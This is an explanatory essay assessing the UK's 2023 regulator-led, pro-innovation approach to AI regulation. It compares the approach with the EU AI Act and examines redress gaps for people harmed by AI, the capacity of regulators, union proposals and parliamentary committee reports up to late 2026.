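# Was the UK's 2023 pro-innovation, regulator-led approach to AI regulation adequate?

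## What did the 2023 white paper propose, and why did ministers and industry think it was enough?

The United Kingdom regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through laws and public bodies that predate the current technology. It has no general AI statute and no AI regulator. Data protection law limits what an AI system may do with personal information, equality law forbids discrimination whether a person or a program causes it, and financial regulation covers AI in lending. Different bodies enforce these rules.

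The government confirmed this arrangement as national policy on 29 March 2023, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A white paper is a formal statement of policy that often precedes a bill, but ministers attached no bill to this one. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles that had no legal force, and promised to monitor the results and legislate if necessary.

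*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the preference for relying on existing regulation through a series of reports from 2017 onwards. In one of them, from 2018, a House of Lords committee thought existing regulation sufficient. Brexit then let ministers diverge from European rules. Boris Johnson's government adopted the label "pro-innovation" and outlined the scheme in a July 2022 policy paper. ChatGPT was released that November, four months before the white paper.

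### The scheme on paper

The government defined AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity means a system learns from data, finds patterns people often cannot see, and may develop abilities its programmers never planned, so its results are hard to explain. Autonomy means some systems reach decisions without anyone's express intent or continuing control, so it is hard to say who is responsible for them. Each regulator could work out a narrower definition for its own field. Ministers expected this loose wording to go out of date more slowly than a list of technologies, and it was workable because no new legal duty depended on whether a product counted as AI.

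The white paper proposed that regulators assess AI by how it is used, rather than by assigning risk levels to whole sectors or technologies (paragraphs 45 to 47). For example, software that spots superficial scratches on machinery poses little risk, even if the machinery is part of critical infrastructure. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Existing regulators in those fields would judge the risk of each use, and would also consider what would be lost by not using AI.

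To keep those judgements consistent, the government set out five principles, which build on a set that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, adopted in 2019:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and someone should keep assessing and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
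- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be clear lines of responsibility at every stage from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome, although the government created no new right to do so.

These principles were non-statutory, meaning the government issued them as policy. Regulators could use them when interpreting and enforcing existing law, but a company did not break the law merely by breaching a principle.

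One of the government's worked examples was a fictional firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants and may mark down groups that employers have rarely hired. With government encouragement, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator, or ICO) and the inspectorate for employment agencies would write joint guidance so that the firm knew how to comply. The guidance might cover what the firm should tell applicants, how it should check for bias and how a rejected applicant could complain.

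The three bodies had no obligation to write that guidance. Some regulators had told ministers that they lacked the statutory basis even to consider the principles, and some respondents to the 2022 consultation thought a non-statutory scheme would be unenforceable. In response, the government said it expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles. It would do so after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, but it could still decide that its sector needed no action. The duty would have strengthened regulators' mandates without in itself giving them new powers to inspect or fine. Ministers would not introduce it if monitoring showed that the scheme worked without it.

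Much therefore depended on monitoring, one of the central functions that government would carry out on behalf of all regulators. Officials would measure how well the framework performed and advise ministers when it needed changing. They would help regulators interpret the principles in compatible ways and find out where a narrow remit, weak powers or missing skills held a regulator back. They would also keep a register of AI risks across the economy and look for those that no regulator covered. The remaining functions were scanning for new developments, educating businesses and the public, keeping UK rules compatible with foreign ones, and supporting a sandbox, where firms try out new products with regulators' help. Government would run all this itself at first and consider an independent body later.

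The white paper set out a timetable. Within six months the government would issue the principles and a roadmap. Within a year it would encourage key regulators to publish guidance and would consult on a design for monitoring the framework, including any "thresholds or triggers" for further intervention. After a year or more it would publish a draft risk register and a first evaluation report, which would consider whether legislation was necessary. Ministers were in effect proposing an experiment, and without monitoring and evaluation nobody could tell whether the framework was working.

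### The case for waiting

Michelle Donelan (2023), in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, put the ministers' case to the House of Commons as Secretary of State for DSIT. She placed the UK between governments with "rigid approaches", which she said put huge burdens on small business, and people who saw no need to intervene at all. Cost was a large part of the argument, because legal advice and paperwork take up a larger share of a small company's turnover, and DSIT's own survey had found that almost 90% of AI businesses were small or micro. A badly drawn law would therefore hurt the start-ups that ministers most wanted to attract.

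Speed was another reason to rely on existing regulators. A statute written around the AI of early 2023 might fit the AI of 2025 badly, whereas a regulator can rewrite guidance in months. Existing regulators also had relevant expertise. A medicines regulator knows how a diagnostic device can injure a patient, and a financial regulator knows how a lender can mistreat a borrower. A new AI regulator would have to learn both fields, and the UK government argued that it would then get in the way of the existing regulators.

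These points share the claim that government should gather evidence before it legislates. If it regulates first and later finds it was wrong, firms bear the cost in the meantime and some products never appear. If it waits, Parliament can still pass a narrow law once a gap becomes clear. The white paper's example was the self-driving car. British road safety relies on licensing human drivers, and no regulator could extend that system to a car without one, so the government had drawn up a separate policy for such vehicles.

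This argument is reasonable and is strongest for harms that are small, visible and reversible. It depends on government noticing a gap in time and on Parliament then acting. The white paper is not quite consistent about Parliament's role, because ministers relied on its ability to bring in targeted measures as evidence emerged, yet put off their own modest duty on regulators until parliamentary time allowed.

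Ministers also cited Sir Patrick Vallance, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who presented his *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023) to the Chancellor in the same month. According to the white paper, Vallance had highlighted that rushing to regulate AI risked stifling innovation. His own wording was more guarded. He described as "the industry view" the claim that regulating emerging digital technologies too early carried the greater risk, and added that the system had to balance clarity and public trust against room to experiment. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, noted that the review had involved close engagement with industry, including techUK, and had adopted several of its members' requests. The review and industry's support are therefore not really independent evidence about when to regulate.

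The Vallance review also called for action. It gave the UK 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places to build foundational AI companies, and warned that other countries were moving faster to give firms clarity. More than ten regulators were directly responsible for digital technologies, and their mandates overlapped and sometimes conflicted. Several struggled to recruit people who understood AI. Vallance wanted a sandbox spanning several regulators running within six months. The government accepted all nine of his recommendations.

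### What industry wanted in return

Computer Weekly's *UK government publishes AI whitepaper* reported the first reactions. Sue Daley of techUK supported a "context-specific, principle-based approach" and added that the government now had to build regulatory capacity, expertise and coordination. Grazia Vittadini, chief technology officer of Rolls-Royce, said the company and its customers would benefit from agile regulation that took account of context. Rolls-Royce makes safety-critical products and already worked under demanding rules, which may explain why it was comfortable with a scheme that left sector regulators in charge.

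Daley's caveat matched what businesses had been telling officials since 2022. That year's consultation drew more than 130 responses. The government said industry strongly favoured a non-statutory start, although the published summary gives no count of who said what. The same businesses complained that regulators imposed conflicting requirements and that finding out which regulator was in charge could be slow and expensive. They warned that this patchwork would increasingly hinder innovation if left unchanged. Many respondents asked for stronger central coordination. Some wanted a new coordinating body, others a lead regulator, and others a bigger role for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four regulators already worked together. Several wanted the government to state clearly which risks were unacceptable.

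Industry therefore backed light rules on the condition that a strong centre would make them coherent, and the UK government promised to provide that centre through the central functions. The reception outside industry was less favourable. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, welcomed the coordination but told Computer Weekly that the approach had significant gaps and was "underpowered" for the task. Paul Nowak, general secretary of the Trades Union Congress, called the commitments flimsy.

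### The European alternative

The rigid approach ministers had in mind was chiefly the European Union's. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems in all sectors by risk and bans a few practices. It also places legal duties directly on companies, with heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and few or none for most others.

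In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) compared the two models two months after the white paper appeared. They judged the British plan against the government's own ambitions to have the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation" system of governance and to lead the international conversation. They saw merit in the plan because risk depends on context and different regulators can try different tools. Governments around the world copied the sandbox for financial technology that the Financial Conduct Authority launched in 2015, and the EU wrote sandboxes into its own draft law. The College of Policing had issued national guidance on live facial recognition without waiting for a statute. But they noted that guidance protects people only as well as the legislation underneath it.

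Roberts and colleagues mostly doubted the conditions in which the plan would operate. The government offered regulators no new powers or money. It was also proposing to require ministerial approval for the ICO's codes of practice and to give the ICO a duty to consider growth and innovation. Roberts and colleagues thought weak checks would lead to scandals, which would erode public trust and eventually harm innovation. They had limited evidence for this forecast, but it relied on a premise the government shared, since ministers had said that people would not adopt AI they did not trust. They recommended giving the principles a statutory footing immediately.

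Another objection is that the approach may not be pro-innovation. Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, argued that entrepreneurs and investors need predictable rules, and that the British scheme made rules harder to predict. They suggested that under a context-specific approach, a self-driving vehicle might face few restrictions in the Scottish Highlands and many in central London, and a developer would have to wait for someone to decide each case. The government had also reserved the right to change course. If Wu and Liu are right, the vague principles would create the uncertainty they were meant to remove. The white paper itself described a fictional insurer that delayed a product because it could not work out which existing rules applied. Adding five broad principles to those rules would not have helped the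 insurer much, but detailed joint guidance might have, so the objection applies wherever regulators failed to write such guidance.

Under the EU's fixed categories, a European company could look up its duties more easily than a British one, but it could not always tell whether they applied to it. Wu and Liu also cite research on the draft EU law that classed 18% of AI systems as clearly high-risk and another 40% as possibly high-risk, while official estimates were 5 to 15%.

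Ritchie and colleagues question the need to choose between regulating a technology and regulating its use. Medicines law does both, since manufacturers must show that a drug is safe enough to sell and doctors must prescribe it properly. They accept that the UK has less room than the EU to set demanding terms, because its market is small enough for companies to leave. But because the EU market is so large, companies that sell in both places may build to the European standard everywhere. Respondents to the 2022 consultation had expected this pattern, known as the Brussels effect. Lighter British rules would then do little for exporters and would mainly benefit firms that sell only in the UK and companies whose systems the EU barely regulates.

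Later events have given some support to the British argument about timing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed much of the AI Act's high-risk regime. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) include those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. The rest of the Act stands. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the original prohibitions and the duties on general-purpose models still apply, and most transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of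 people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

When the European Commission proposed the delay, it reported that member states had been late to appoint authorities and that the technical standards companies needed were missing, which threatened to raise costs and slow innovation. British ministers had predicted similar problems with early legislation. But the problems lay in preparing to enforce the high-risk rules, and the Commission did not conclude that the rules themselves were mistaken. The revision also counts against the belief that statutes cannot keep up with AI. Roberts and colleagues had expected that revisions would be impossible once the Act became law, but the EU revised it within two years. The high-risk rules do not yet protect Europeans whom a hiring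 system treats unfairly, but unlike people in Britain, they have a date for that protection.

### Three tests

The comparison with Brussels cannot settle whether the British approach was adequate, since much of the European regime has yet to operate. The government's own promises make a fairer standard. It said that its framework would address real risks, and that officials would find a remedy where a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit. It said that expert regulators would apply the principles with the powers and resources they had, and it admitted that many had gaps in their skills. It said that it would monitor the whole and change it, by legislation if necessary, as the technology moved. Each promise can be put as a question with an answer in the record since 2023:

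- Are harms covered? When AI injures someone or treats them unfairly, some existing law should apply, and the person should have a practical way to use it.
- Can regulators act? The body responsible should have the legal powers, staff and money to investigate and to enforce.
- Does the framework adapt when gaps appear? Government should detect the gap and close it before the harm becomes widespread.

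## Did existing law protect people from harm by AI?

The UK government stated in its 2023 white paper that the scheme "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage", so anyone harmed by AI would have to rely on laws made for other purposes. The government said it was not yet clear whether consumer law would protect people well enough when a product or service contained AI, or how far tort law, under which people sue for civil wrongs, would fill the gap. It also asked the public whether the existing routes to redress were adequate.

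### A rejected job applicant

Suppose Good AI Recruitment Limited, a fictional firm in the white paper, uses shortlisting software that marks down a qualified applicant because employers have rarely hired people of her ethnic background for similar jobs.

The Equality Act 2010 covers job applicants, so she could bring a claim in an employment tribunal. The software probably does not use ethnicity directly, so she would most likely have to argue indirect discrimination, meaning that a criterion applied to everyone put her group at a particular disadvantage. To show that, she would need figures on how candidates from different groups had fared, which the employer and the recruitment firm hold. If she could establish facts from which a tribunal might infer discrimination, the employer would have to disprove it. The employer could also defend the criterion as a proportionate way of meeting a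 legitimate aim.

Data protection law also lets her ask for the personal data the firm holds about her, and it gives her extra rights, including human review, if software alone made a significant decision about her. If a recruiter looked over the shortlist before sending the rejections, the firm may argue that software did not decide alone and that those extra rights do not apply. She can complain to the ICO, which can investigate and fine the firm, but she would have to sue to get compensation.

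The other two bodies in the example offer her less. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can investigate employers and support selected cases, but it does not rule on individual complaints. The inspectorate for employment agencies mostly enforces rules on matters such as fees and pay.

All these routes depend on her suspecting the software. Computer Weekly's *TUC says government is failing to protect workers from AI harms* reports a warning from the Trades Union Congress (TUC) that many workers do not know AI plays a part in decisions about them, including hiring. A rejected applicant knows even less than an employee, because she never sees the workplace or meets colleagues who might compare experiences with her.

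The joint guidance imagined in the white paper could have helped her, but the three regulators do not appear to have issued it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), DSIT did issue guidance on buying and using AI responsibly in recruitment. This may help a careful employer, but DSIT does not inspect employers or hear complaints, so the applicant's legal position stayed the same.

### Where the protection ran out

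The most detailed early test of the government's claim that existing law covered AI was the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), published that July. The institute drew on desk research, two expert roundtables and a national survey, and commissioned a legal analysis from the law firm AWO. AWO's lawyers took three imagined cases and asked what protection a person would have if the government carried out its plans, including a data protection bill then before Parliament. They rated each case on five questions:

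| Imagined case | Legal duties before use | Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Could the person detect and prove it? | Right to redress | Practical to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI manages shifts at work | Limited | Unlikely | Low to medium | Medium | No |
| AI analyses biometric data for a mortgage application | Medium | Medium | Poor | Good | Yes |
| A government chatbot advises benefit claimants | Low | Very unlikely | Poor | Medium | Yes |

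The mortgage applicant is the best protected, which supports the ministers' confidence in expert sector regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority concentrates on one sector and has strong enforcement powers, and the Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints for free. But AWO's lawyers thought even this applicant would struggle to discover the harm, because the algorithm's reasoning was so opaque.

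The worker was in the weakest position. A tribunal could hear a discrimination claim or, for some people, a claim under employment law, but neither covered a general worsening of working conditions. For a breach of data protection law, the worker had to bring a civil claim in court. The benefit claimant could appeal without great expense, but only after the chatbot had given the wrong advice, because the ICO took a light-touch approach to public bodies.

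These ratings are lawyers' judgements about hypothetical cases, so they do not measure how often such harm occurs. They were also based on the assumption that a bill would pass, but it never became law. However, the worker's difficulties came mostly from legislation already in force.

The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded from this and its other research that large parts of the economy had no regulator clearly responsible for applying the principles. Nobody comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, even inside regulated industries. An uneven set of bodies oversaw policing and education. Government departments that used AI to detect benefit or tax fraud often had no direct regulator, and neither did private businesses such as shops. People in all these areas depended mainly on data protection and equality law, and AWO thought it unrealistic to expect the ICO and the EHRC to enforce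 those laws thoroughly enough.

The institute therefore objected strongly to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which ministers intended to make data protection cheaper for businesses. Existing law prohibited organisations, with a few exceptions, from making significant decisions about people by automated means alone. The bill would have lifted that prohibition in many cases and required safeguards instead, such as a way to contest the decision. It would also have limited most record-keeping and accountability duties to high-risk uses of data. The government was relying on existing law to control AI, as its white paper set out, while proposing to weaken one of the few laws that applied in every sector.

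That bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, but the next government made a similar change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions to software if they inform the person and let them challenge the decision and have a human review it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity. For an ordinary job applicant, the rule on automated decisions has become looser since the white paper, though the new safeguards could still help someone who learns of the decision and asks for a review.

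The institute made 18 recommendations. It wanted ministers to review people's rights under data protection and equality law, legislate where those rights fell short, and publish a single plain statement of them. It also asked the government to explain who would apply the principles where no regulator was in charge, possibly through a "backstop" regulator. Its other proposals included clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, a stronger legal duty on regulators, and money for consumer groups and unions to hold users of AI to account.

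The institute's most practical idea was an AI ombudsman. Anyone who suspected harm could complain to this one office, which would help resolve the complaint or pass it to the right regulator. Officials would also learn what kinds of harm people were experiencing, which they needed to know for the monitoring planned in the white paper. The institute pointed out that businesses were getting a joint advisory service and a sandbox to help them follow the rules, while the government had proposed nothing equivalent for the public. It suggested a pilot, which would have been an inexpensive way to test its claim that harmed people had nowhere to go. An ombudsman would still have depended on people noticing that AI had affected them.

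### The unions' case for a law on AI at work

In its reply to the white paper consultation, the TUC said that existing employment law offered "some important and useful protections", including rights under data protection, equality, contract, and health and safety law, but it objected to the gaps between them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, a 2021 legal report identified 15 gaps and proposed remedies such as making employers disclose high-risk uses of AI in the written terms they give new staff. That would help employees but not rejected applicants, who never receive those terms.

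In April 2023 the TUC called the white paper a "dismal failure" and asked for a duty on employers to disclose how they used AI and a right to human review of AI decisions. A year later it published a complete model statute, the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (Allen and Masters, 2024). Allen and Masters drafted it with advice from a committee that included techUK, the Ada Lovelace Institute and MPs from several parties, although the policy was the TUC's own.

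Most of the bill's duties would apply to "high-risk" decisions, meaning those that could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker, employee or jobseeker. The definition included decisions that AI merely supported. A recruiter who approved the software's shortlist would therefore not remove the applicant's protection. The chief clauses were:

- Employers would have to assess a system's risks to safety, equality, privacy and human rights before using it, and repeat the assessment at least once a year.
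- Workers and jobseekers could demand a personal explanation of a high-risk decision that might harm them, and have a human reconsider it.
- In a discrimination claim, the employer would have to prove that the system had not discriminated. An employer that had neither built nor modified the system would have a defence if it had audited the system thoroughly before use.
- Employers could not use emotion recognition to a worker's or jobseeker's detriment, and dismissing someone through unfair reliance on a high-risk AI decision would be automatically unfair.
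- Employers would have to consult recognised trade unions at least a month before high-risk use began, and every 12 months after that.

Allen and Masters explained that people would enforce these rights in the employment tribunal, where each side normally pays its own costs whatever the result. The change in the burden of proof would matter most to the rejected applicant, because the employer would have to produce the evidence that she cannot obtain. In April 2026, *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) also recommended a reversed burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination.

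The bill would have placed some burden on employers. An initial risk assessment had to cover a dozen matters, including the system's logic and the data behind it, and a small employer buying ready-made software might not be able to address them all. Allen and Masters would have let ministers exempt microbusinesses from the duties or relax them, and the audit defence would have given larger employers a clear way to limit their liability. In that respect the bill was more predictable for business than five broad principles. It also included a right for employees to disconnect from work, which has little to do with AI and made the bill harder to accept as a narrow fix.

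Ministers did not take it up. Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* records that the government had confirmed in its February 2024 consultation response that it had no current plans for AI legislation. The government did accept, in a passage Taylor Wessing quotes, that every country would eventually need to legislate "once understanding of risk has matured". Paul Nowak responded in a TUC statement that the government was "ducking this issue" and leaving workers and businesses without certainty. Waiting makes sense for risks that nobody yet understands, but there was less reason to wait on biased recruitment software, a risk officials understood well enough in 2023 to use as their own worked example.

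### The copyright code

Ministers also tried a voluntary solution to the dispute over copyright. AI developers train their models on large amounts of text, images and music, and many writers, artists and publishers object that developers use their work without permission or payment. The white paper left this dispute outside its scope (paragraph 34), and the government dealt with it separately, following a recommendation from Vallance. The Intellectual Property Office, which is responsible for copyright policy, brought the two sides together to write a code of practice. In February 2024 the government announced that the two sides could not agree on one.

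In December 2024 ministers consulted on changing the law to let developers train AI on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Many in the creative industries opposed this. While Parliament was debating the 2025 data Act, the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make developers disclose which copyright works they had used. Ministers resisted, and the final Act instead required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment.

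The argument was still going in March 2026. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), a Lords committee found that creators' protections were under threat but did not think copyright law was outdated. The committee blamed widespread unlicensed use of protected works and limited transparency. Much like the rejected job applicant, a novelist may have a good legal claim against a developer but no way to learn whether her book was in the training data.

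The code's failure does not count directly against the 2023 approach, because the white paper never claimed to settle copyright, but it does show a weakness of voluntary agreement. Neither side had much reason to compromise, since developers could continue training without a deal and rights holders might win their claims in court. The government also had no rule ready to impose if the talks broke down. The five principles were similarly voluntary, but the regulators applying them could at least fall back on existing powers, and their staff had no commercial interest in the outcome.

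### What the polls can show

Campaigners for legislation often say that the public supports them. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, surveyed about 4,000 people in Britain and published the results in June 2023. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulations, 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human, and 54% chose clear explanations of how AI works. When asked who should be responsible for the safe use of AI, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer. Among those aged 18 to 24, 43% chose the companies developing AI, compared with 17% of those over 55.

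The TUC commissioned a YouGov poll to accompany its bill. YouGov surveyed 2,324 adults online on 4 and 5 April 2024, according to the TUC, but put the questions only to those in work. Of those workers, 69% agreed that employers should have to consult staff before introducing new technologies such as AI. The law firm Reed Smith cites an April 2024 survey in which over 70% of working adults opposed using AI to make decisions about hiring, firing, performance or bonuses.

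The two institutes repeated their survey in late 2024 with about 3,500 people, and the share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose to 72%. This is better evidence than the TUC's 69%, because the institutes asked a similar question twice and had no bill to promote. The TUC's figure may also be too high, because people tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them.

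None of these polls asked people to choose between the government's approach and an AI Act, or told them what a new law might cost. Someone who wants "laws and regulations" might be content with the Equality Act if it worked. The results therefore show wide demand for explanations and for appeals to a human, but not majority support for any particular bill. The government endorsed both as principles without giving people a new right to either.

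### The human rights committee's verdict

By 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, had carried out the fullest official examination of these problems. In July 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether existing law was sufficient. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions, with witnesses from technology companies, regulators, universities and campaign groups, as well as the AI minister. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the committee described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused".

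The committee had heard about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and facial recognition in public places without consent. This testimony shows how harm occurs but gives little idea of how common it is. The committee's legal criticism, which does not depend on frequency, was that people often did not know AI was affecting them, and that opaque systems made it hard to identify the cause of a harm and obtain a remedy.

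In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee also faulted existing laws for applying mainly when somebody uses an AI system, which places responsibility more on the user than on the designer. Large developers can pass liability by contract to customers who have fewer resources and know less about the system. An employer that buys biased software may then face the tribunal alone, although only the developer could have corrected the bias before sale.

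The committee asked for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 formal recommendations among the committee's 59 findings. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before use, and everyone in the supply chain, including developers, would have to take reasonable care to prevent harm. Organisations would have to tell people when AI significantly affected them. The committee also wanted stronger rules on automated decisions, under which merely having a human in the process would not count as meaningful involvement. The new regulator would be a central contact for people with concerns about AI, which would meet part of the need that the Ada Lovelace Institute's ombudsman was meant to address.

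Some of the committee's proposals go much further than closing the gaps in redress requires. It proposed banning several uses of AI, including software that infers emotions, and banning the development of very powerful systems that could escape human control. A government could give job applicants a right to an explanation without deciding whether to adopt these bans. The committee wanted lighter duties for low-risk systems, and it did not present the EU's approach as a finished model. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country's current approach was fit for purpose.

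The bill that ministers had been promising since 2024 would probably not have met these concerns. A witness in a session transcribed by UK Parliament in October 2025 expected it to cover only "tomorrow's models, not today's" and to do little about systems already in use. Nine days after the human rights committee reported, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government's formal reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November, but in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, ten campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that it had not been issued.

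## Were the regulators able to do the job?

People who cannot tell that software has treated them unfairly depend on a regulator to find out, but the UK government acknowledged in the white paper that many regulators were not ready. Its research had found gaps in regulators' technical expertise, their knowledge of how companies were using AI, and their ability to share what they learned internally and with each other (paragraph 103). Ministers suggested a common pool of experts, or more support for joint work between regulators, and asked for views on the pool.

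The government already had a detailed study of regulators' capacity to deal with AI, the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), which its Office for AI had commissioned. The study drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Are regulators fit for AI*, the researchers also piloted a questionnaire for tracking every regulator's readiness, but found that no single list of UK regulators existed. They compiled their own, which included both the Farriers Registration Council, which registers people who shoe horses, and the Bank of England.

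The researchers found significant gaps in the regulatory system as a whole, in each organisation and among individual staff, at large regulators as well as small ones. Interviewees most often described organisational gaps, saying their regulator struggled to absorb new knowledge about AI, share it and apply it to existing work. They largely blamed a lack of strong senior leadership. One interviewee complained that people at different regulators talked about the same thing in different ways. These were staff opinions, and staff who want a bigger budget have some reason to stress what they lack, but the government's own research had broadly similar findings.

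The study proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which regulators could join voluntarily. It would train their staff, build shared software tools and look for risks that no regulator covered. The interviewees did not want a single AI regulator, and they thought a unit inside government might threaten their independence. They preferred an independent research institution, a description that fitted the Alan Turing Institute itself. The government decided in the white paper to keep the central functions within government, and it does not appear to have funded the hub.

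### What the regulators said about themselves

In February 2024 ministers asked 13 regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. Each had to analyse the risks in its sector and compare its current capability with what it needed. All 13 replied, and the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists their updates. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK Regulatory Outlook May 2024* (2024) noted a "wide variation" in how far they had engaged with AI.

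The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was among the best-equipped regulators. It has several thousand staff and is funded entirely by fees from the firms it regulates. It decides which firms may operate and can fine them. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* explains that the FCA can also use existing rules on senior managers' accountability when a firm buys its AI from an outside supplier. After the FCA published its AI update, Travers Smith's *The FCA and Bank of England's "strategic approach" to AI* told firms to expect questions about how they had identified and managed the risks of their AI.

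The EHRC was in a much weaker position. It has about 200 staff and a government grant of about £17 million a year to enforce equality law against every employer, landlord, shop and public body in Britain, and it cannot issue fines. In its update, it said its budget limited how far it could respond to AI. It therefore had to choose a few cases that might influence other organisations. For example, it helped to fund a claim against Uber Eats by Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who had lost access to the company's app after facial recognition checks failed to match his face. Uber Eats settled the claim in March 2024.

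Even a large regulator that charges industry may not be free to spend more. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) quotes Dame Melanie Dawes, chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom, on the Treasury's "flat cash budget cap", which had held down Ofcom's spending for years. She said Ofcom would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI. Ofcom, the FCA, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had nevertheless all told the committee they were well placed to respond to AI in their sectors. Smaller bodies were less confident. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises government on ethics, had heard from regulators that tight finances limited the speed and scale of their AI work.

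This uneven capacity mattered because the EHRC had so little money and had to cover some of the widest gaps between sector regulators, such as recruitment.

### Ten million pounds and two warnings

Ministers offered regulators £10 million in February 2024. The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* said the money would "prepare and upskill" them. Divided equally among the 13 regulators that published updates, it would have come to about £770,000 each. That would have been enough to employ seven or eight specialists for a year, assuming a cost of £100,000 per person.

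The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee divided the £10 million among 14 regulators and calculated that each share equalled about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. But a regulator does not need a budget in proportion to the sales of the companies it oversees. Ofcom's preparations for the Online Safety Act 2023, which gave it extensive new duties, are a better guide to what a new remit costs. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that Ofcom expected to spend about £169 million on these preparations by March 2025. Regulators did not need as much to apply the five principles, which gave them no new duties, but £10 million for all of them was small even as a start.

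The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee first warned ministers in August 2023, in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). It wanted the government to review gaps in regulators' powers and build a stronger coordinating centre. It also called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session starting that November, since the planned duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles already required legislation. If ministers missed that session, the committee expected no new law before late 2025.

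In its November 2023 reply, the government said it wanted to learn about the capabilities and risks of AI models before legislating. That was a much better reason to delay rules for the most powerful models than to delay the duty, since ministers had already written the principles. The next month, Donelan told the committee there would be no AI bill before the election.

In May 2024 the committee still thought regulation by sector was right, according to its release *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. But it called the £10 million "clearly insufficient" and suggested a levy on industry to supplement it. The government had agreed to review gaps in regulators' powers, but the committee pointed out that Parliament no longer had time to close any before the election. It asked the next government to publish the review and to report to Parliament every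 quarter on whether the approach was working.

The new Labour government replied in January 2025. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, ministers said they were "committed to ensuring that regulators have the right expertise and resources" and promised more funding for AI skills. They also pointed to a new Regulatory Innovation Office, which would help regulators update their rules, approve products faster and work together, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Neither the review of gaps nor any quarterly report appears to have followed.

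### The competition regulator's early start

The best evidence for the 2023 approach comes from the CMA, which enforces competition law. In May 2023, weeks after the white paper, it began a review of foundation models, which are AI models that are trained on very large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. It did not need an AI law to do this because it already had the power to study markets.

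The CMA published its first report that September. It thought foundation models could bring lower prices and better products, but warned that a few firms might come to dominate. It proposed principles for a healthy market, such as continuing access to computing power and data for new developers, and a real choice of models for customers.

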